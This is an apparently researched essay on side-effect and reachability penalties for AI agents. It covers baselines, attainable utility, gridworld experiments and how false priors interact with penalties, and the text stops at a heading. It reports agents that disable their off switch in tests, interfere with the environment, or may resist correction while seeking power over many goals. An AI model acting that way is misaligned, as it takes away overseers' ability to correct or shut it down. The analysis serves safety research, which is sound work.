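A real agent can't examine every possible future, and if it plans too crudely, it may miss an option's value even when its beliefs are correct. In the forest example with p = 0.5 and good soil, an agent that looks only one period ahead values keeping the forest at 0.5 and clearing it at 0.6, so it clears the forest. An agent that looks two periods ahead but replaces every uncertain reward with its average makes the same mistake, because it values keeping the forest at 1.1 and clearing it at 1.2. Fisher and Hanemann describe this use of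 averages as a common tendency in cost-benefit analysis.

An agent that estimates values by simulation can also go wrong by chance. Suppose p is 0.3, so keeping the forest is worth 1.22, slightly more than clearing it. The agent simulates ten futures and uses the share in which the plant appears as its estimate of p. It clears the forest if the plant appears in two or fewer, which happens about 38% of the time. More simulations make this error less likely.

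In this case, giving the agent a separate reason to keep its options open can help without changing its beliefs. The agent that relies on averages would choose correctly with a shadow tax of 0.2 on clearing. But calculating the right tax requires the value of the plan that uses the research, and an agent that knows this value can choose correctly without the tax. An agent that can't calculate that value would need a simpler rule for valuing its options, which may set the tax too low or too high.

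## What a reachability penalty measures, and the choices built into it

An agent that can't calculate the full value of its options could instead lose some reward whenever it closes one off. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a penalty of this kind, which reduces the agent's reward when it makes states of the world harder to reach. The penalty is meant to prevent side effects, which are disruptions that the task doesn't require. For example, an agent carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase because knocking it over doesn't reduce its reward. A designer can't list everything the agent should leave alone, so the penalty has to come from a general measure of disruption.

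### The penalised reward

After each action, the agent receives

r − β·d(s; s′)

Here r is the ordinary reward for the task, s is the new state, and s′ is a baseline state used for comparison. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference between them, and the weight β sets how much reward the agent loses for it. (This β has nothing to do with lever β or with the level of pessimism in Cohen and Hutter's agent.)

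A penalty lets the agent weigh disruption against reward. If the designer instead forbade it to make the starting state unreachable, it could never make an omelette, because it can't put an egg back together. Suppose that breaking a vase and breaking the eggs each have a deviation of 0.5, and that a shortcut through the vase adds 0.05 in reward while the omelette adds 10. If the agent incurs each penalty once, any β between 0.1 and 20 makes it walk around the vase and still cook. With a smaller β it breaks the vase, and with a larger one it doesn't cook.

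### Reachability in a room with two vases

Krakovna and colleagues assume that the environment is a Markov decision process with a given set of states. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ under any policy

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state that is two certain steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 1, time doesn't matter, and reachability is the highest probability of ever getting there.

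There are two ways to turn this into a deviation measure:

- Unreachability: d = 1 − R(s; s′)
- Relative reachability: d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability over all states, counting states that have become easier to reach as zero loss.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate relative reachability using a room with two vases, which the agent can break but not repair. The room has four states: both vases intact (s₁), only the first broken (s₂), only the second broken (s₃) and both broken (s₄). The table extends their example to all four states and to unreachability, with s₁ as the baseline.

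| Current state | Unreachability | Relative reachability, γᵣ = 1 | Relative reachability, γᵣ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, both intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂, first broken | 1 | 1/2 | 0.475 |
| s₃, second broken | 1 | 1/2 | 0.475 |
| s₄, both broken | 1 | 3/4 | 0.7 |

The four states have reachabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81 from s₁, but 0, 1, 0 and 0.9 from s₂. The agent has lost reachability of 1 for s₁ and 0.9 for s₃, and dividing the total of 1.9 by 4 gives 0.475.

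Unreachability is at its maximum once one vase breaks, so the agent has no further reason to spare the other. Relative reachability still increases when the second vase breaks, but by less. In a room with many vases, each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The first vase therefore adds 1/2 to the deviation, the second 1/4 and the seventh 1/128.

Counting how many states the agent can still reach can miss a loss that relative reachability captures. Suppose the second vase is broken in the baseline, while the agent has broken the first and left the second intact. The agent can reach two states from either s₂ or s₃, so the count shows no loss. Relative reachability gives 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach s₃. Krakovna and colleagues raise the same objection to penalising a loss of empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over future states.

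### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state. This works if the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise the agent also loses reward for changes that others cause. In one of the test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can't reach any state that contains the dish, so a starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

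The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that state too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for removing it. In the baseline, the vase breaks. If γᵣ is below 1, the agent loses a little reward at every step after removing the vase, because it needs more steps to reach the states with a broken vase. Once it has collected its reward, it can avoid these losses by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

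The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent incurs a single penalty for removing the vase, when it receives the reward, and can't reverse that penalty by putting the vase back.

However, a direct comparison at each step misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact just afterward. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the vase is broken in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore extend both states into the future, assuming inaction, and compare their discounted averages of reachability. If the agent puts a vase on a belt and it breaks two steps later, and the agent could have saved it until then, the loss is multiplied by γ², or 0.81 when γ = 0.9.

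*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a case that this extension doesn't solve. An agent has to open its front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, the baseline of doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the vase stays intact in the comparison, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

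For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends inaction from the start, whereas the 2018 paper favoured the stepwise version. Inaction from the start allows offsetting again, which is desirable when the agent closes the door but undesirable when it returns the vase to the belt. The 2020 paper proposes using the task reward to distinguish the two cases. For example, the agent could get a reward in every state where the vase is off the belt, instead of a single reward for removing it.

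Inaction can also be a poor baseline. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. An agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the stepwise baseline compares the spill with a wrecked car. Chance events cause another difficulty. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of coming in and breaking a vase. The agent should not stop the visitor, but it should not break the vase itself when nobody comes. To tell these cases apart, it would have to know whether the visitor would have come, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to implement this outside a simulation.

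Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli point out in *Conservative Agency* (2019) that choosing a baseline also means assuming something about the world. A designer who chooses the starting state assumes the world was already usefully arranged. One who chooses inaction assumes the processes already under way will arrange it usefully, and one who chooses stepwise inaction assumes they will keep doing so in response to the agent.

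### Adding up what someone might want later

Relative reachability is a special case of a more general formula:

d = Σ wₓ × f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here x ranges over things someone might want later, Vₓ is how well the agent could achieve x from a given state, and wₓ is the weight given to x. The summary function f determines which differences count. Truncation counts only losses, while the absolute value also counts gains. Unlike quasi-option value, the formula accounts for which of these things are likely to prove worthwhile only through the weights.

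In relative reachability, each x is a state the agent might need to reach, every state has the same weight, and f is truncation. Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces the states with a set of reward functions and uses the absolute value. Averaged over n auxiliary reward functions, it is

d = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

where Vᵢ is the highest value attainable under the i-th function.

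Suppose the two-vase room has three such functions, with values scaled between 0 and 1 and γᵣ = 0.9. The first gives a reward of 1 per step while the first vase is intact, the second does the same for the second vase, and the third gives 1 per step while the first vase is broken. Breaking the first vase lowers the first function's value from 1 to 0, leaves the second's at 1 and raises the third's from 0.9 to 1. The deviation is (1 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.37. With truncation it would be 1/3.

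Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch becomes better able to earn almost any reward. Truncation ignores this gain, whereas the absolute value penalises it. But the absolute value can also discourage the agent from making useful improvements, as Krakovna and colleagues note.

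The original penalty in *Conservative Agency* compares the auxiliary values attainable after each action with those attainable after doing nothing. It divides the total difference by the total value attainable after doing nothing, then multiplies the result by a weight λ, which has the same role as β. The paper loosely interprets λ as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 but ends the episode, every auxiliary value falls to 0, so the penalty is λ and the total reward is 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, this total is negative and the agent never finishes.

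The auxiliary functions don't have to include the reward the designer really wanted. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small mazes. Their explanation is that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve often makes many others harder too.

Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar sum in 2020 from the idea that the agent may get another task in the same environment. They give the agent extra reward for its ability to complete that task:

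extra reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × R(s; gᵢ)

Future task i is to reach the goal state gᵢ, and F(i) is the probability of that task. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, as if a new task might begin at any step. The paper uses a "simple uniform prior", which makes every state equally likely to be the goal. If the starting state is the only possible goal, the formula just rewards the agent for being able to return there.

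In the two-vase room, with γᵣ = 0.9, the average over future goals is 0.9025 when both vases are intact and 0.475 when the first is broken. An agent that earns reward for a high average also has a reason to interfere. Suppose that, if the agent does nothing, the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and can't return. The agent gains by preventing this if

F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1)

With γ = 0.9, the agent interferes unless the task of reaching state 1 is at least ten times as likely as the task of reaching state 0.

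To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary agent that starts from the baseline state. The real agent gets its reward for a future task only once both have reached the goal, so it gains nothing from being faster than the imaginary one. If nothing happens by chance, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. In the example, the average for the agent that broke the first vase falls to 0.4275, which is 0.475 below the average for both vases intact. This difference equals the relative reachability in the table.

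### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties on agents that learned by trial and error in small grids, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Each environment had a performance measure, hidden from the agent, that tracked how well its behaviour matched what the designer really wanted. They scaled this measure so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and the undesired behaviour scored 0.

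| Environment | Undesired behaviour | Score without a penalty | Penalties that scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the dish off the belt | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase | Putting the rescued vase back | 0.98 | With the inaction baseline: discounted unreachability, discounted relative reachability and every variant that used absolute values |
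| Box | Pushing a box into a corner for good | 0 | Unreachability with every baseline |

In the box environment, the agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal. It couldn't return to the starting state after pushing the box in either direction, because it ended up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty was therefore 1 either way, and the agent took the shorter route, which left the box stuck in a corner. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties were higher for the corner, and agents with these penalties scored close to 1.

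Unreachability did well with the starting-state baseline in the sushi environment because the penalty had no effect on the agent's choices. The agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three environments. Undiscounted relative reachability also did well in all three with the inaction baseline when it counted only losses. In a fourth environment, with an off switch, the researchers had no results for the stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, and left it alone when the measure also counted gains.

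For each penalty in each environment, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest hidden score in the last 100 episodes. The successes therefore show that some weight works if someone who already knows the right behaviour chooses it. The failures are stronger evidence, because unreachability scored 0 in the box environment even with this help.

In the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used a fairer rule that didn't need the hidden score. They chose the highest β that still let the agent earn full reward on its current task. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start still pushed the box into the corner. It also left two side effects per episode in the two-box puzzle and three in the three-box puzzle. The exact version of the future-task reward avoided every side effect wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory with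 three boxes. A neural network that approximated it averaged 0.22 side effects in the original box environment and 1.04 in the three-box puzzle.

### Later attempts

In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) tried to do without the baseline, because working out what would have happened otherwise requires a known causal model. They trained a function h to increase over time as an agent acted at random, so states that tend to come later get higher values. The agent then loses β times any increase in h. Breaking a hundred vases raises h about a hundred times as much as breaking one, whereas relative reachability levels off after the first few.

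The random policy now serves as the baseline, so the result depends on the choice of policy. If h were learned from the behavior of an artist who repairs broken pottery, intact vases would look like the later state. The agent also loses reward when h increases, no matter who causes the increase, so this penalty could again give it a reason to interfere.

Robot planners can directly estimate how much effort future tasks will take if they know which tasks are likely. In one example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot that considers only its current task moves a block out of its way into space the next task needs, and then has to move it again. A robot that considers future tasks makes a small extra effort to put the block in a free area the first time.

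Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the choice of weight. Their penalty resembles attainable utility, but it compares scores from any set of evaluators, and the weight λ changes as the agent acts:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures harm from the latest action, α is the acceptable average loss, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful one. In a text-based game, the agent with a target of 10% committed avoidable ethical violations in 10.9% of steps, compared with 21.5% without the penalty.

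The long-run guarantee holds only if someone observes each loss and a baseline action with no loss is always available. The weight rises only after harm has occurred. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

Similar penalties can also make agents based on large language models less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant favours that harmed an absent team. A direct penalty on this harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours designed as traps, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

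Other work on these agents classifies actions by how well someone could undo them. *POLAR* (2026) derives a graded score from an ontology, a formal description of how types of things relate. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better planner can't make an action easier to undo, so designers have to change the tools. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, assign software tools to five classes, from those that only read data to those whose effects nobody can undo, such as tools that send messages to outsiders.

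These classes rely heavily on judgement. Sufi, using suggestions from an AI system, rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft label for only 75 of them; most of the other ratings were more cautious. Waghmare and Sufi also found that restoring a saved copy of a file can erase changes a colleague has made since. An agent that tried to return a shared folder to its starting state would do the same kind of damage as the agent that takes away the customer's sushi.

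### What the designer has to supply

The designer must make at least six choices before an agent can calculate a reachability penalty.

| Choice | What it decides | Setting in the 2018 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| State description | Which differences between situations count | Every distinct arrangement of the grid |
| Weights over states | How much each lost state costs | Equal for all states |
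| Baseline | Which changes count as the agent's doing | Starting state, inaction or stepwise inaction |
| Discount γᵣ | Whether delay counts, or only permanent loss | 0.99 or 1 |
| Summary function | Whether gains cost reward too | Truncation or absolute value |
| Weight β | How much reward the agent gives up to avoid a loss | Best of eight values by the hidden score |

Weighting states equally is not neutral, because the penalty depends on how the states are described. Suppose a room contains one vase, and the description records only whether it is broken. Breaking it makes one of two states unreachable, so the undiscounted deviation is 1/2. If the description also records which of ten shelves an intact vase stands on, breaking it makes ten of eleven states unreachable, and the deviation rises to 10/11. If the description leaves out the vase, there is no penalty for breaking it.

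A designer could choose unequal weights, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning them from human feedback. The weights can change the result as much as the description does. If the state with both vases broken in the two-vase room has a weight of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, an agent that breaks both vases has an undiscounted deviation of only 0.03.

The penalty also ignores how much reward the agent would lose on the way to a state, so a state it can reach in one step still counts as almost fully reachable even if that loss would be huge.

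### Two beliefs the agent starts with

The agent also has to estimate which states it can reach. In the 2018 experiments, it first assumed that it couldn't get from any state to any other, and added connections as it observed them. That initial assumption is a prior belief about the environment, and it can make the penalty too large or too small.

The first time an agent opens a cupboard, for example, it has never seen the cupboard close, so it treats the closed state as unreachable and incurs the penalty for a permanent loss. Conversely, if the agent in the two-vase room knows what happens when it breaks the first vase but has never broken the second, it believes it could never have reached s₃ or s₄ anyway. It therefore puts the deviation for breaking the first vase at 1/4 instead of 1/2. In the experiments, the agents corrected such errors by exploring at random over thousands of episodes,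 each starting afresh.

Waghmare and Sufi make a similar assumption when they class unrecognised tools as least reversible. But their system then requires a person's approval, whereas a learning agent acts on its own estimate.

The other belief is about what happens when the agent does nothing. The 2018 experiments used a perfect model of this for the inaction baselines, but a real agent would need its own forecast. The agents in the 2020 experiments learned from their own experience of doing nothing and assumed that nothing would change in states where they hadn't tried it. This worked about as well as an exact model in those small grids. But an agent driving on a winding road would, under the same assumption, predict that the car stays where it is when the agent does nothing.

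### Histories that never repeat

All the reachability measures so far assume that the agent can return to a state, which AIXI can never do because its state is its whole history.

Suppose an agent lives for 10 steps and at each step can do nothing, move a chair or burn down the house. If its observations are completely predictable, each sequence of actions produces a different history, so there are 59,049 complete histories. Whichever of the three actions the agent takes first, it can still reach 19,683 of them, though each first action leaves a different set.

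With inaction as the baseline and equal weights on the complete histories, moving the chair and burning down the house both have a relative reachability of 1/3, and the unreachability of the baseline is 1 in both cases. With the starting state as the baseline, even doing nothing has an unreachability of 1, because the agent can't return to an empty history. If the agent lives forever, equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many histories.

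The designer therefore has to add a rule that assigns each history to a state, based for example on where the furniture is and whether the house is standing. The reachability of a state is how reliably and quickly the agent can arrive at any history assigned to that state. The agent can put the chair back but can't rebuild the house, so the two actions now get different penalties. AIXI would calculate these reachabilities using its mixture.

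The designer has to choose a description, since none is automatic. The simplest is the latest observation, but then the agent isn't penalized for damage it can't see. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a version for large state spaces, which gives the agent credit for reaching states similar to the target. To use it, the designer would have to decide how similar two histories are.

The penalty could also use the agent's beliefs as states. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) relies on a standard result that a problem with hidden states can be treated as one with visible states if the agent's beliefs are part of the state. But beliefs often don't return to their earlier values either. In the first two-lever example, a single pull of lever α permanently moves the agent's belief in the generous environment away from 1/2. A penalty on making belief states unreachable would therefore discourage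 the agent from learning which environment it is in.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses beliefs differently, averaging each auxiliary utility over the hidden states the agent considers possible. His penalty is the average change in these expected utilities after an action. The designer still has to specify the hidden states and a utility for each of them. Nayebi defines the penalty for a single round, in which the agent updates on its own action and a person's reply. If it also updated on what it saw next, it could lose reward merely by observing. For instance, an agent that gave a vase a 50% chance of being intact, and then found it already broken, would lower its expected utility for an intact vase from 0.5 to 0 without having touched it.

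Attainable utility does not need states if each auxiliary reward depends on the history. One such reward could be 1 whenever the agent's camera shows an intact vase. But if the agent could get the same reward by pointing its camera at a photograph, breaking the real vase would hardly change the attainable value, so the penalty would be close to zero.

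## Whether a reachability penalty corrects a bad prior or replaces one bias with another

Researchers designed these penalties mainly for agents with a wrong reward function, not a bad prior. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, study only side effects that would remain even if an oracle found the best policy for the given reward. Such an oracle rules out mistakes about how the world works, which an agent with a bad prior makes even if its reward is exactly right. Whether a penalty helps such an agent depends on whether its false beliefs make it too bold or too cautious.

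### A penalty on clearing the forest

In the forest example, the reckless agent assigns probability 0.1 to the plant being there and believes the soil is good, so it clears the forest at once. If half of such forests contain the plant, the agent would do better to wait for the researchers and clear the forest only if they find nothing.

Now suppose the agent is penalized for clearing. The deviation is the unreachability of the standing forest, which is 1 after clearing, so each penalty is β. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized once, when it clears. With the baseline of inaction from the start, it is penalized in every period in which the land is cleared. The table gives the value of each plan under the agent's beliefs. These numbers are hypothetical, like the rest of the forest example.

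| Plan | No penalty | One payment | Payment in every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 1.2 | 1.2 − β | 1.2 − 2β |
| Wait, then clear if there is no plant | 1.14 | 1.14 − 0.9β | 1.14 − 0.9β |
| Never clear | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

If the penalty applies only once, no β produces the right plan. Waiting lets the agent avoid the penalty only if the researchers find the plant, which the agent considers unlikely, so waiting looks better than clearing now only if β is above 0.6. But if β is above 0.4, the agent would no longer clear in the second period, because clearing an ordinary forest at that point gains only 0.4. The agent clears at once if β is 0.42 or less, and never clears if β is higher.

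If a designer started with a high β and lowered it step by step, the agent would do nothing and then suddenly destroy the forest. Lindner and colleagues warn that tuning can cause such a jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Citing *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), they add that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely.

With a payment in every period, clearing now earns one payment more than clearing later, and any β between about 0.055 and 0.4 makes the agent wait. If half of such forests contain the plant, waiting raises the agent's average reward from 1.2 to 1.3. If the agent was right that only one in ten does, waiting lowers it to 1.14. A designer who is unsure which figure is true can expect the penalty to raise average reward only if they give the first a probability above 37.5%. The penalty therefore helps only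 if the designer has better information about forests than the agent's prior contains.

In this example, the penalty works much like a change of belief. Without the penalty, the agent waits if it gives the plant a probability above 0.25. With β = 0.07, this threshold falls to about 0.064. If β is between 0.1 and 0.4, the agent waits even when it is certain that there is no plant, because waiting incurs the penalty for one period instead of two. It loses 0.1 in reward by waiting and learns nothing useful.

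### Agents that are already too cautious

Under an inaction baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty and no action earns a bonus, so the penalty can only make acting less attractive compared with doing nothing. It does not change the behavior of the lazy agent in the two-lever example, because neither lever closes off any options and so neither is penalized. The agent still never tries the better lever, because it gives the generous environment a weight of only 0.03.

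The penalty can make a fearful agent worse. The fearful agent in the forest example gives barren soil a probability of 0.7, but without the penalty it would still clear a tenth of the forest to test the soil. By its own beliefs, this experiment is worth 0.835, compared with 0.78 for leaving the forest alone. If the penalty applies in every period to the area cleared, the agent expects a penalty of 0.2β for the plot and about 0.24β for the chance that it clears the rest later, which it would do if the soil is good and there is no plant. The experiment stops being worthwhile when β exceeds about 0.125.

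A β of 0.2 would therefore correct the reckless agent but also stop the fearful one from clearing its plot. With good soil and a 50% chance of the plant, the fearful agent would earn 1.1 on average instead of 1.29. It might still clear a much smaller plot, because the largest plot worth clearing shrinks from about a fifth of the forest to about 6%. Under a prior that predicts hell for felling a single tree, even a 6% plot is too large.

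Under a dogmatic prior, the penalty can remove the agent's only way out. Suppose that the dogmatic policy π is to do nothing, that ε is 0.1 and that the agent pays β at every step for which the baseline state is unreachable. Without the penalty, the agent may leave π once it expects less than about 0.09 from staying, because it then has little to lose. But it believes with probability 1/(1 + ε) that departing leads to hell, from which it can't return. If it calculates the penalty from this belief, then

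value of departing ≤ (ε − β)/(1 + ε)

With β at 0.1 or more, this value is never above 0. The value of doing nothing is always above 0, because the ordinary mixture ξ always assigns some probability to future reward. The agent therefore does nothing forever, even if it gets no reward for it. In reality it could clean the floor and return to its starting place, so the correct penalty for cleaning would be zero.

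A dogmatic policy may also be destructive. Suppose π incurs the full penalty at every step, and leaving π would end the penalty if there were no hell. The agent expects the same penalty in hell, so the penalty gives it little reason to leave. If π earns 0.5 per step, the agent keeps obeying for any β below 4.5 when ε = 0.1, and for any β below 49.5 when ε = 0.01.

### How the penalty inherits false beliefs

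Krakovna and colleagues calculate reachability from the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. AIXI would have to take these probabilities from its own mixture, so a prior that distorts its reward estimates can also distort its reachability estimates.

The robot at the hatch gives 90% probability to a world in which the hatch leads to heaven. If it knows the shaft has no exit, a penalty can keep it from entering. If ξ predicts no reward inside, entering is worth 0.9 − β. Cleaning is worth 0.8, so any β above 0.1 keeps the robot out.

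A slightly different prior defeats this. Let the favoured world contain both heaven and a ladder back to the building, and let δ be the probability the robot gives to everything else. It then expects the building to be unreachable with a probability of at most δ, and entering is worth at least

1 − δ − δβ

The robot enters for any β below 1 when δ = 0.1, below 19 when δ = 0.01, and below 199 when δ = 0.001. Whatever β the designer chooses, some universal prior makes the robot enter.

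Under the indifference prior, the agent believes its actions have no influence on what it will observe. If the designer describes states by observations, the agent therefore expects no action to make any state unreachable, so the penalty is zero for every action, including burning down the house.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) reports a related weakness in another kind of penalty, one for departing from a trusted policy. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the trusted policy is a Bayesian imitation of a person, it has to be uncertain about what the person would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to many things the person would never do. If it gives such an action a probability of 1%, an agent that takes the action adds only about 6.6 bits of divergence from the imitation, whereas its divergence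 from the real person would be infinite. The paper finds that designers need a fairly tight limit on the divergence to keep the agent from pursuing near-maximal reward, and that more training data lets them relax this limit only extremely slowly.

Checking the agent's estimate of value doesn't solve this problem either. *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests stopping an agent from taking high-impact actions whose value is low or very uncertain, such as restraining a person who might commit a crime. The robot with δ = 0.001 would pass this test, because it is nearly certain that the hatch has a high value.

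### The argument that a penalty is only another prior

Leike and Hutter don't discuss penalties, but their results on copying policies suggest an argument against them. An agent with a penalty still follows some policy, and an AIXI without a penalty can copy that policy exactly over a finite lifetime if it has a suitable universal prior. Over an endless lifetime, it can come as close as desired to the policy's value if the policy is computable. A finite record of an agent's behaviour therefore can't show whether the agent has a penalty or an unusual prior.

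For one kind of penalty, the link is more direct. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while charging it for departing from the original model, again measured by KL divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under this penalty satisfies

new probability of a text ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the original model produces one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the probability of the second answer rises to about 0.45. The prior here is over the model's behavior, not over environments, so the result doesn't show that a reachability penalty is equivalent to a set of beliefs about environments. Lindner and colleagues mention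 a similar Bayesian reading of impact penalties in general, in which the penalty encodes prior knowledge and its weight controls how far the agent may depart from that knowledge.

Designers can also build the same caution into either the agent's beliefs or its values. Ebtekar and Cohen note that instead of adding very negative rewards to the agent's prior, designers could keep modelled rewards between 0 and 1 and count every undefined reward as −L.

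But the results on copying policies apply to every correction, including a trusted mentor or a better prior, so they can't show that a penalty is worse than the alternatives. They also require the designer to know the desired policy, because the matching prior has to contain it, whereas a designer can write down a penalty without knowing what the agent will do in each situation. The argument establishes only that a penalty, like a prior, makes the agent prefer some policies to others, and that the designer has to justify that preference.

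#### State weights and reference machines

The usual equal weights over states are hard to justify, because a designer can bring the deviation for breaking a vase as close to 0 or 1 as they like by changing how much detail the description records. More detail about the intact vase raises the deviation, as in the example with ten shelves, and more detail about the broken pieces can lower it. If the description distinguishes 99 arrangements of the pieces and only one intact state, and the agent can rearrange the pieces, breaking the vase makes only one state in 100 unreachable.

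The choice of state description is thus at least as arbitrary as the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine causes a predictor to make only finitely many extra errors. No similar result limits the effect of changing the state description, because the agent receives no evidence that one way of counting states is better than another.

One answer is to use so many measures that no single choice matters much. Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An agent that gained great power could hardly avoid disturbing some of these facts. It might later set them all to whatever values it liked, so the aim is to stop it before then. The random auxiliary rewards in attainable utility work similarly.

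This answer assumes that large disruptions affect many things at once, as they do in the familiar world. AIXI's class of environments also contains worlds in which destroying the house leaves all the listed facts unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein's agent would estimate its impact by comparing the probability of each outcome with and without its own activation, and these probabilities also come from a prior. Adding measures makes the penalty less dependent on any one of them but doesn't correct a false belief about what an action does.

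### Protection against a wrong reward

The best argument for a penalty concerns wrong rewards, which better beliefs can't fix. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward is wrong. The designers can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment stays broken. Because the equipment could have made many kinds of product, losing it affects almost any goal the designers might have had in mind.

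Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turn this into a Bayesian problem. The agent doesn't know the true reward function but has a probability distribution D over the possibilities. At each step, there is a probability p that the designer reveals the true one. (This p has nothing to do with the plant.) Until then, the agent's best policy maximises

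average reward − (p/(1 − p)) × (average attainable value from the baseline − average attainable value from the current state)

at a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The averages are over the reward functions in D.

This formula settles two of the designer's choices, the weight and the baseline. If the designer expects to correct the agent after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight is 1/9. For 100 steps, the weight is 1/99. An agent that nobody will ever correct has no reason to keep options for a later correction. The baseline doesn't affect the agent's choices, because it is the state that a fixed policy would have produced from the start, and the agent's actions don't change it.

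In the forest with the village, the agent had true beliefs (a 10% chance of the plant, and good soil), but the designer had left the villagers' water out of the reward. A penalty in every period, with β between about 0.055 and 0.4, makes that agent wait, which raises the outcome from 1.2 to 1.47 when the water is counted. A better prior over plants and soils could not have achieved this. If the reward was in fact complete, the same penalty lowers the outcome by 0.06, so the penalty is worthwhile on average if the designer gives an omission of this size a probability above about 18%.

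Turner and colleagues tested this idea on an agent with an attainable-utility penalty, correcting the agent at step 10. They drew 1,000 reward functions at random and compared the agent's score under each with the score of an agent without the penalty. In a maze where the agent could push a crate into a corner, the penalised agent did better for 78% of the reward functions. In a maze with a person walking back and forth, it did better for only 49%, and they don't know why the results differ. A score averaged over many possible goals therefore may not show whether the penalty helps with the designer's actual goal.

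The theory still needs a prior, because D is one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that D is hard to specify and call the choice of baseline and summary function "more of an art than a science". They have not derived any existing penalty from their formula. Unlike relative reachability, the formula also rewards gains, and they warn that an agent trying to increase its ability to achieve many goals may prevent people from correcting it.

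### Four further arguments for a penalty

#### People can read and tune it

A prior over every computable environment is much harder to inspect than an impact penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an agent with a working penalty would be relatively transparent, because its task can be simple and the penalty's purpose is clear. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a similar weight as a budget for how much reward an agent will give up to let another agent carry out one of its own options.

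But a designer who can read β may still be unable to predict its effect. In the forest with a single payment, reducing β from 0.43 to 0.41 changes the agent's plan from never clearing to clearing at once. The problem is worse in a chaotic world, where any ordinary movement may change the weather weeks later. Lindner and colleagues point out that a detailed comparison with inaction then penalises almost everything the agent does. A high weight stops it from acting, and a low one may allow real damage. This affects agents more when they predict consequences more accurately. *Low impact agency* concludes that balancing the penalty against the task is an open problem even when the penalty function is correct.

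#### Misleading evidence does not weaken it

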